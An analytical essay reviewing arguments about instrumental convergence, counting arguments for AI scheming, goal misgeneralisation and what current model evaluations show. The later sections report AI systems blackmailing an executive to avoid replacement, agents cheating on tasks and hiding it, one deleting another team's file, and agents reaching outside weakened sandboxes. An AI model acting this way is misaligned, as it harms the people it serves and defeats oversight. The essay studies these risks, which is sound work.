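Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has shut down and can never leave that state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move at once to any of three other states and stay there has a power of 3/4, because it can pick the state with the highest reward, and the highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average.

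These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only a function that rewards shutdown and nothing else, shutdown is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing which functions to include. They take any reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour one state over another.

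One of their main results is that if one state has at least as many options as another, at least as many relabellings give it more power than the other state as give it less. A state has at least as many options as another if, after some renaming of states, the agent could do everything from the first that it could do from the second. A related theorem covers actions that lead into different regions, one large and one small. If the agent cannot reach either region any other way, and the large region contains a renamed copy of the small one, then at least as many relabellings favour entering the large region as favour entering the small one. Both results hold for every discount rate and every starting reward function.

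### Counting end states

A small example shows how the count works. An agent can either shut itself down or enter a room, where it must settle in one of three end states. Shutdown is also an end state, and the agent can never leave an end state. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent is patient enough that only the end state it reaches matters.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards. In six of them, shutdown gets the reward of 4, so the agent shuts down. In the other 18, an end state in the room gets the 4, so the agent avoids shutdown. This happens in three-quarters of the cases because three of the four end states are in the room, not because the agent fears death or especially likes the room.

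The theorem is a real answer to the suspicion that people who expect AI to resist shutdown are just projecting human instincts onto machines. But an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone, since the three end states might be reading, gardening and making tea. As Thorstad notes, power in the theorem's sense is equally useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales.

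Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they extrapolate this from their results and do not prove it. Thorstad accepts that shutdown avoidance would lead to catastrophe if an agent thought it had to disempower humanity to stay switched on. He thinks the theorem is more naturally a reply to people who say that we could just switch off an AI that was already trying to take over, because it doesn't explain why the AI would try.

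Thorstad's next objection is to the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters Dreamland, it can never leave. The comparison with the first count is easier if we keep the shutdown state and add a Dreamland with ten end states. There are then 14 end states, all with different rewards. If every assignment of rewards is equally likely, each of the 14 is equally likely to be the best.

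| End states in the model | Best is shutdown | Best is in the room | Best is in Dreamland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, and the room as a single state | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | – |
| Shutdown, and three states in the room | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 | – |
| The same, with ten states in Dreamland | 1 in 14 | 3 in 14 | 10 in 14 |

The theorem is still true in the bottom row, where the room has a better end state than shutdown in three-quarters of the assignments. But in about 71% of the assignments, the agent now goes to count sheep. If such counts are a good guide to behaviour, Thorstad argues, designers can easily make AI safe by giving it a Dreamland. If they are not, perhaps because a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then counting states isn't enough to predict that agents will avoid shutdown.

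A defender of the thesis might say that the alternatives to shutdown really are different from one another. A world with a million extra paperclips differs from a world without malaria in ways that matter for many goals, while the choice between two ways of counting sheep matters for hardly any. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which goals agents are likely to have and which differences they would care about. Counting relabellings was appealing because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary. The top two rows of the table have the same problem on a smaller scale, since the chance of avoiding shutdown rises from 50% to 75% just because someone has described the room in more detail.

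Thorstad also doubts that relabelling rewards reveals much about any actual agent. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are again 24 ways to rearrange the numbers, and in 18 of them his favourite option is a crime. But his values came from his upbringing, not from shuffling these numbers, so it would be absurd to conclude that he is lucky not to be a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the share of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous.

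People can predict rolls of a die by counting its faces because the die's symmetry is a reason to expect each face equally often. A prediction based on counting goals needs a similar reason. The theorem does not address whether training resembles a draw from the possible rewards.

### Random desires without a bias towards survival

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that these will be drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether decision theory gives any reason to expect the agent to do what Bostrom thinks it will.

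He calls the agent Sia. Sia assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, including its own actions, so it might, for example, dislike interrupting its calculation of pi to kill everyone. The numbers for all outcomes have the same average, each number is equally likely to fall above or below that average, and knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much it likes the others. Sia always chooses the action with the highest expected value.

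If Sia faces a single decision between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds whatever the actions are, so Sia is no more likely to protect its life than to end it, or to gather resources than to give them away. This result matches the top row of the table, where the room is a single state.

Gallow does find three biases, though. One is that when there are three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of an action with only one possible result is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. The value of an action with many possible results is an average of many such numbers, which will usually be near the middle. The best of several options usually has an extreme value, so it is more often an action with only one possible result. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing each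 of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%, from the least uncertain option to the most.

Sia also tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered a different prize on each of five days, but the game ends as soon as it takes one. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the five, so there is a four in five chance that it will turn down the first day's prize. This is close to the result Turner and colleagues proved.

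Sia's remaining bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. It can change its desires and get *a*, keep them and get *a*, or keep them and get *b*. If the values Sia assigns to these outcomes all come from the same distribution, there is a two in three chance that it will keep its desires, because it keeps them in two of the three outcomes. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

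Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent from abandoning a goal, because an agent that has done so is no longer failing to pursue a goal it has. They may be right, but an agent that judges its next action by its current goal will still usually have a reason to refuse the change, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

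Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. In one of his examples, a game of Russian roulette, Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so, other things being equal, Sia is much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option.

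The same reasoning leads to the result about shutdown, although the two results look like opposites. The dead end is shutdown in the theorem's example and the safe option in Gallow's game. A bias towards having more choices will protect an agent's life only when staying alive keeps those choices open.

None of Gallow's biases clearly leads to human extinction. The world might be more predictable without people, but a plan to get rid of them could depend heavily on how they responded, which would leave a lot to chance. People might restrict Sia's choices, but other agents also create decisions for Sia to make, so a future without people might contain fewer choices.

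Gallow also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". If someone asks him to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people prefer round numbers, but he is still very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be unlikely to do either. Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false, and that the "grains of truth" in it do not by themselves support Bostrom's later claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

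### How far more power is always better

Christian Tarsney assesses instrumental convergence more favourably in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* On his definition, an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of sun.

Tarsney assumes even less than Gallow does about an agent's goals. He assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order, that no assignment is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. If the position expands the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will accept a small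 risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

On this definition, survival usually counts as power. A dead agent has only one prospect, whatever happens without it. A living agent can get roughly the same prospect by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Free information has a similar advantage, because an agent can ignore it. Tarsney's result is compatible with Gallow's game of Russian roulette, because neither choice in that game includes everything the other offers. The safe option gives up the later rounds, and playing carries a risk of death.

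Most real choices are like that, which Tarsney recognises as a serious limitation. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose if nothing more is known about their goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets it veto one outcome, leaving each of the others with a one in three chance. The second lets it boost one outcome's chance to one in two, leaving each of the others with a one in six chance.

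An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth will want the veto, which guarantees it a good result, whereas the boost leaves a one in six chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome will want the boost, which gives it a one in two chance of success, compared with one in three under the veto. Neither ability is more powerful in a sense that would predict both choices, so predicting an agent's choice requires knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

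The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and every agent of the kind Tarsney studies would find it at least as good as any other position. Most of them would be tempted to seek it unless they could already expect to do very well without it, or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a world of many powerful agents, like the human world today, even the strongest would not have a good chance of getting such power. Seeking power would be risky and would mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that convergence might then be of relatively little use for predicting how AI agents would behave. How much we can predict from the thesis therefore depends on a forecast of how dominant some future AI will be.

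Tarsney is also less reassuring than Gallow about probability. He says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a danger has to be likely before it matters, but it doesn't establish that the chance is that high. Tarsney says explicitly that he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random.

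He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way to anyone who suggested something else, then each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

### Does conflict lead to destruction?

An exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* is about what follows if humans and AI do want different things. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and his co-authors, gives convergence as one reason to doubt that the goals of extremely powerful AI systems would keep them from destroying humanity. Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not entail destruction.

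Svarc compares AI systems to nation-states, which pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict. Those facts alone give little reason to think that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. A serious argument would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people in charge of them. Similarly, Svarc imagines himself as a father who needs some power and resources to look after his children. It doesn't follow that he should want more no matter how much he already has.

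For these reasons, Svarc thinks the argument would need a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk. According to this claim, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI would have the best overall chance of achieving its goals by pursuing power, even if this destroyed humanity. The claim resembles Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the word "plausible" restricts it to goals that AI systems might realistically have, which makes evidence about how people will build those systems relevant.

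In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point and say that they never meant to prove that alignment will fail. But they question the comparison with states, which keep the peace partly by deterring one another. Deterrence requires two sides of roughly comparable strength, and humanity might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, and they think nation-states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction in that time too.

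They suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about the world AI systems will operate in. People might constantly destroy and replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. Under such conditions, a desire for power or survival would be more likely to end in catastrophe. The argument then depends on three probabilities: that the AI will seek power and self-preservation, that people will treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe will follow if both happen. If these were, say, 50%, 30% and 20%, and bad treatment was no more or less likely when the AI sought power, the probability of catastrophe by this route would be 3%.

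Cappelen and colleagues need no more than that, because they use convergence only to take a few percentage points off the chance that alignment will succeed. This use is sensible, and with it they concede most of what Svarc wanted. The figure for bad treatment is a forecast about human behaviour and doesn't depend on what most possible goals have in common. People could make the forecast false by treating AI systems better.

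### What the thesis is conditional on

The convergence thesis is stronger than a possibility claim. The orthogonality thesis needs only one possible agent for each combination of intelligence level and goal, while the convergence theorems cover all the goals in their models and identify what more than half of them favour. One AI that let people switch it off would not refute the convergence thesis. A critic would have to show that there is no such majority or that there is no good way to count goals.

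The claim is also conditional, because it applies only to agents that have goals and choose the best means to them. Gallow asks why a superintelligent system should have desires at all, when it might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things. He sets the question aside, and Thorstad sets aside a related doubt about whether real AI systems will behave as if they were maximizing anything. If they do not, the theorems will still be true but will not apply to those systems.

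The instrumental convergence thesis does not imply that anyone will build agents of this kind, or that the ones people build will have typical goals. Turner and colleagues write that they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. They leave it to future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to the policies real systems learn in training.

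## From possible goals to the goals that training produces

The orthogonality thesis requires one possible agent for each goal, and the theorem about optimal behaviour counts goals. The third step of the argument for AI risk needs something else, the probability that a company's training run will produce one goal rather than another. The chance of a dangerous system is the sum of those probabilities over all the dangerous goals:

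P(dangerous goal) = Σ P(training produces *g*), for every dangerous goal *g*

If the orthogonality thesis is true, the sum includes some dangerous goals, and if a strong enough version of the convergence thesis is true, it includes many. But the sum can still be small if every term is tiny.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, and 990 of them would lead a powerful AI to take power from people. If training picks a goal at random, and every goal is equally likely, the chance of a dangerous system is 99%. Now suppose that developers test each system, scrap it if it behaves badly, and train another. Systems with safe goals always pass. The forecast then depends on how often the dangerous ones get through:

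| Chance that a system with a dangerous goal passes the tests | Chance that a system that has passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 1% | about 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1% |

Every row has the same list of goals. Real training adjusts one system a little at a time instead of drawing finished systems from a list, but it also makes some goals more likely than others, and the forecast depends on how much more likely. The top row describes a real possibility, since a dangerous system would always pass the tests if it understood them and behaved well until they were over.

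### The case for counting

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for getting power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the current "episode", the period over which training pushes it to earn reward.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer will score well only if its goal is close to what they reward. It might want gold coins, or the reward itself, or round gold things, if coins are the only ones it ever encounters. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness over all time, and it would collect coins for as long as that helped it do so. Many more goals are therefore compatible with being a high-scoring schemer than with being any other kind of high-scoring model. The conclusion of the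 "strict counting argument" is that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a weaker version, the "hazy counting argument". The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He prefers this version because training might favour one whole class of models over another. For comparison, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the ratio is some evidence of where Bob had dinner, but weak evidence if he loves Mexican food. Carlsmith admits that the hazy version is "not especially principled".

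The hazy version is stronger because it claims less. Training rewards behaviour and cannot reward goals directly, a model that understands its situation could behave well in pursuit of almost any long-term goal, and nobody has shown that training favours good goals by a wide enough margin. Because the last premise is about what researchers currently know, the conclusion is a forecast based partly on their ignorance, and it should change as they learn more.

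Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has learned long real-world tasks through the standard methods of 2023. He says this is a gut estimate. He also warns that counting possible goals can mislead by neglecting how strongly training selects among them. For example, before a model understands its situation, training penalises long-term goals whenever they reduce its reward.

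Scheming might not even protect the schemer's goal. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn a fortune for charity, while a machine keeps altering his brain to make him stack better. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or at least wanting to support very different charities.

### Belrose and Pope's attack on indifference

Belrose and Pope (2024) begin *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parody of the strict counting argument. A neural network overfits if it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. There are far more ways to match the examples and be wrong about everything else than to match them and be right. By the strict counting argument's logic, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

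One of their examples is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network was trained on just 992 problems. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems is about 430 million digits long. Almost all of those ways get most of the answers wrong, but networks trained on this task learn to solve new problems.

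Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that matched their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training somehow avoided these networks, even though many were close to the one it found, which got about 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice, but elsewhere the probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two outcomes are that an event happens and that it doesn't, the principle assigns any event a 50% chance.

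A blog post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle. It asks how likely a random straight line between two points on a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the line is chosen.

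A commenter objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Evolution has still produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs were useful. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that favours "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution favoured legs.

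Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support a number that low. If counting is worthless, we still don't know what training favours, and 0.1% is as much a forecast about training as 25% is. They do mention some positive evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But they discuss this evidence very briefly, even though their estimate has to depend mostly on it.

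They also doubt that an AI system has a "true" goal behind its behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies could be aiming at flies or at little black dots. Where nearly all such dots are flies, either aim feeds the frog, so evolution did not have to select between them. In their view, training likewise needs only to produce the right behaviour in every situation that a system is likely to meet. That is reassuring about familiar situations, but the argument for AI risk is about new ones, such as when an AI system first gets a real opportunity to take power.

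### What defenders of counting reply

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope by extending the example of Bob. If we learn that Bob went golfing last week in a town with ten cinemas for every golf course, we learn about his taste in leisure but hardly anything about where he eats. In the same way, training might avoid overfitting and still produce schemers. To rule that out, a critic would have to name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but a schemer's goal might be very simple. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about what training favours would matter far more than any count.

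Evan Hubinger, another researcher who has argued that scheming is a serious risk, said that the parody counts the wrong things. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour tends to have more settings than complicated behaviour, so someone counting settings would predict that networks learn to add. Turner, the first author of the theorem about optimal behaviour, answered that nobody understands the parameters well enough to say how many settings produce schemers. Hubinger's correction seems right, but it makes the counting argument depend on a number that nobody has.

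In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that the comparison with overfitting does not hold for schemers. Training corrects a network that gives wrong answers, but a schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal is, so there is nothing to correct. He was assuming a powerful system that can already plan ahead and deceive people. He would accept that counting provides negligible evidence if there were other reasons to think such a system would not scheme. The number of goals a schemer could have therefore matters much less than whether training produces systems that plan and deceive in this way.

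### Values an agent could easily have had

Turner now strongly criticizes the way people use his theorem. He thinks it was a mistake to treat reward functions as an AI system's goals. In most modern methods, the reward controls how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the network after each action. A system trained this way need not have reward as its goal, or be the best possible policy for any simple goal. Turner still expected goal-directed systems to seek power, but he no longer thought his theorems showed what trained systems would do.

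Thorstad's example of the old lady is also relevant to training. An agent that is willing to be shut down is lucky only if it could easily have had other values. Different parents, genes and upbringing would have changed Thorstad, but he does not find it plausible that he could easily have come to prefer robbing the old lady to helping her.

Thorstad thinks the same is true of a superintelligent system that has learned its values in a reasonable, imperfect training environment. Its moral learning could be far from perfect and still lead it to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This is a good objection to using rearrangements as a guide to what training will produce. It is less convincing as reassurance, because it assumes that training resembles a decent upbringing in the ways that matter. A system could also be able to work out which option is better without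 being motivated to choose it.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to include training in the mathematics. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

Take any training-compatible goal that favours shutting down. Now swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The agent will prefer to carry on, because it can collect the larger reward again and again. Neither state came up in training, so the altered goal fits the training record exactly as well as the original did. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* altered versions that favour carrying on. The share of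 training-compatible goals that avoid shutdown is then at least:

*n* / (*n* + 1)

With nine such states, it is at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every goal in the set equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
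- The agent gives enough weight to later rewards.
- From the new situation, the agent cannot get back to any state it visited in training.

The random draw is the weakest of these assumptions. It gives equal weight to everything that matches the training record, and the same assumption would imply that a network trained on 992 sums can't add. The last assumption makes this worse because it removes any connection between the new situation and anything training could have influenced. The theorem shows what would follow if training taught an agent nothing about how to behave in new situations.

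Turner made a similar criticism, using a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was always near the top right corner during training. If all the training-compatible goals were equally likely, the mouse would hardly ever care about cheese or that corner in a new maze. The real network tended to head for the top right and look for cheese there, roughly as Turner had predicted. Krakovna replied that the goal set was never meant to predict behaviour in general, only a tendency to seek power. That tendency may well exist, but the proof derives it by assuming that the goals are equally likely, which is a poor model of the mouse. Krakovna and Kramar call this a simplifying assumption and ask for work on how likely it is to hold.

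### Two ways to learn the wrong goal

Two better-known reasons to expect training to go wrong don't depend on the principle of indifference. One is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward something other than what they want. Thorstad describes an early case, from 2017, in which an agent in a simple simulated world earned reward for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. The agent stopped watering and put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry tomatoes.

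Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when developers reward exactly what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an early example, published in 2022. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. In training, going to the end had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin.

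These are historical examples from small systems, but language models can go wrong in similar ways. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions to which the correct answer was A. The model learned to choose answers by position, even though all the training data was factually correct.

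In each case, the system learned something that had correlated with success in training. Mis-specification and misgeneralisation therefore give a reason to expect goals that are wrong but close to what the developers wanted, rather than goals drawn at random. Whether such goals could be catastrophic depends on how close they are to the intended ones, and on how a very capable system would act where the two differ.

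Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, considers how far an AI system's values could be from ours without being worse than leaving the future to other people. People's values differ from one another, so there must be some such distance, but nobody knows how large it is. Some people think value is fragile, because a future that lacked just one thing we care about might be worthless. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks very wrong, but AI systems that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, but training on many examples tends to produce smaller errors.

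Thorstad also doubts that the early examples scale up. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and narrower as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and he points out that no known example comes close to the kind of misgeneralisation needed for catastrophe.

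The GPT-4o exchange shows that the model understood the instruction better than a system with a crude hand-written goal would have. But it is weak evidence about what a superintelligent system would do, because a schemer would give the same answer. Grace also makes an exception for this case, since if training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, its real values could be almost anything, and the comparison with faces no longer helps.

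*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argues that artificial general intelligence trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and pursue them by seeking power. Each stage is plausible, but turning this "could" into a forecast would require a probability for each. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and predict that systems built with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that they support this prediction with an analogy to natural selection rather than with data. The analogy may help show how selection can go wrong, but it does not show how often companies' training methods will go wrong.

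Forecasters who expect trouble disagree about which goals training will produce. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists several hypotheses about the goals of Agent-3, a fictional future system. Its goal might be reward or a high score for its own sake. It might instead be things that went together with reward in training, including knowledge, power and resources, or something else, perhaps left over from early training on internet text. These possibilities call for different precautions, and we can't work out which is most likely by counting them.

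### A prediction about training methods

The agent that ignored the coin was easy to fix. The researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, and the agent learned to go for it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that this might not have worked, because the agent could have learned any of an astronomical number of strange rules that also fit the new levels.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a theory of why the training method matters. Standard training aims for the highest average score. Suppose the coin is at the end of the level in all but one of 1,000 levels. An agent that always goes to the end will succeed 99.9% of the time, so training that gets close to the best possible average may not correct this behavior. Another method tries to minimize the agent's largest regret, where regret is the gap between its score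 in a level and the best possible score there. The one unusual level matters much more under this method, because the agent fails it completely.

The paper proves that misgeneralisation is possible even when training nearly achieves the standard aim, but not when it nearly achieves the regret-based aim. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the policies the theory requires. Such methods can help only with situations that designers can put into training. Designers can simulate an opportunity to take over the world, but a capable system might notice the simulation.

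Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, reduce alignment to a question about generalisation. Developers write down many specific requirements, train a system on some of them, and ask whether it will meet the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua establish how much independent testing is enough to give rigorous evidence that it does. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and when learning will carry over to requirements the system was not trained on.

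*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* discusses a model that predicts an AI system's motivations from the behaviour that training selects. Even if two systems behave well and almost identically in training, they can produce radically different results once people start using them, depending on their motivations. The model leaves out how a system's motivations might change when it reflects on them, which the paper's author considers a serious omission.

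The third step of the argument for AI risk is therefore a prediction about particular training methods, and it can hold for some methods and not others. Carlsmith's 25% estimate was for the standard methods of 2023. He thought fairly simple changes might lower it, such as training on shorter tasks or searching harder for bad behaviour before a model understands its situation. He also expected the risk to rise as models became more powerful.

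## What tests of current models show about possibility and frequency

Researchers can also test models that companies have already trained, without knowing what goals training tends to produce. Tests can demonstrate that a model is able to behave in some way, which takes only one clear case. They can also measure the rate at which the model behaves that way under stated conditions, such as in 5 of 100 attempts at a particular task.

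A demonstration settles a possibility claim. A rate can support a forecast, but only for conditions like those of the test. Forecasting how often a model will misbehave in actual use means adding up all the conditions it will meet there:

P(misbehaviour) = Σ P(*c*) × P(misbehaviour | *c*), for every set of conditions *c*

A test measures the last factor under the conditions its designers chose. Few tests measure how often those conditions come up, which depends on what people ask the model to do.

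Finding no cases of a behaviour in a test does not prove that the behaviour is impossible. If a model cheats on 12% of tasks, and each task is independent of the others, it still has about a 5% chance of not cheating on any of 23 tasks. Even a low rate will probably produce at least one case over enough tasks. At 0.8% per task, the chance of at least one case is about 55% over 100 tasks and 98% over 500.

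### A staged case of blackmail

The best-known demonstration is probably *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model had a harmless business goal and could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. In some versions, the company was about to replace the model with a newer one. In others, the company had changed direction, and the model's goal no longer fitted its plans.

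In one scenario, the emails revealed that the person in charge of replacing the model was having an extramarital affair. The model could try to prevent the replacement by threatening to expose it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made this threat in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Across the scenarios, models from every developer sometimes harmed the company they worked for when there was no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal.

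The researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to succeed, so the 96% rate applies to an engineered dilemma. The problem disappeared in the versions with neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over its goal, which are the conditions under which most office software runs.

In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If its conclusion influenced its choice, tests that models can recognize will make them seem safer than they are. But the runs may also have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned the conclusions at random.

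In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They compare the field to 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could learn language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

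In a famous example from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan or just noticed some water and a bird. A model's blackmail email can also be interpreted in several ways. The model might be protecting its goal, continuing the kind of story in which such emails usually appear, or doing what the set-up seems to call for.

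*Agentic Misalignment* is less anecdotal than the story of Washoe. It covers many runs of many models and includes versions without a threat or a conflict for comparison. This partly answers the criticism by showing that the threat and the conflict made a difference, but it doesn't establish why. A possibility claim doesn't depend on the model's motive, which makes no difference to the person receiving the email. The motive matters a great deal for a forecast, however, because a model that wants to survive and a model that completes familiar stories will behave differently in situations nobody has tested.

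### The same behaviour at very different rates

By late 2026, researchers were publishing many more rates. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools, cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is its average over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

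"Cheating" covers more than tampering with the score. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

All 20 models that Gray Swan tested cheated at least once, so the claim that a model can cheat is true of each of them. Their rates of cheating varied widely, from 0.8% to nearly 80 times that. Even among Google's models, the rates differed by a factor of about eight. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five of the leading models that the UK AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks also cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

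Anthropic has tested whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Both models can reach outside a weakened sandbox, but a forecast based on Mythos 5's rate would have been far too high for Mythos 5.2.

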